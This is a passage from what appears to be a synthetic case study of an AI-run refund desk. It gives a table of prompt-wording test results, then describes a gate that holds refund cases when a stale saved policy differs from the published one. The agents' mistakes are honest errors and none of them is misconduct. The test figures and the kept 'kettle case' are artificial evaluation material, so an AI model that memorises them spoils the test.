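| None | 0 of 8 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
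| "Always refund the full price" | 8 of 8 | 3 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Open the published policy | 7 of 8 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The better wording does not affect the look-alikes, which are clearance items and parts of sets. But in one of the first eight cases, both agents use the saved copy instead of the published policy. The supervisor stores the lesson as a temporary measure and asks for an enforced rule.

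The existing scanner runs only before the 6 p.m. payments, so it doesn't cover the coordinator's replies to customers or the refunds that the supervisor approves one by one. Under the new rule, the harness compares the two policies whenever a case needs one of them. If they differ, or the published page doesn't open, the gate holds the case.

In the test, the gate holds all 40 cases, including the 32 that the desk would have got right without it. After the engineer updates the saved copy, all 40 refunds are correct. The shop accepts the delay because replacing the copy takes only a few minutes. Once the rule is live, the supervisor deletes the note and the engineer withdraws the extra permission. The kettle case stays as a test, labelled with the policy version under which $48 is correct.
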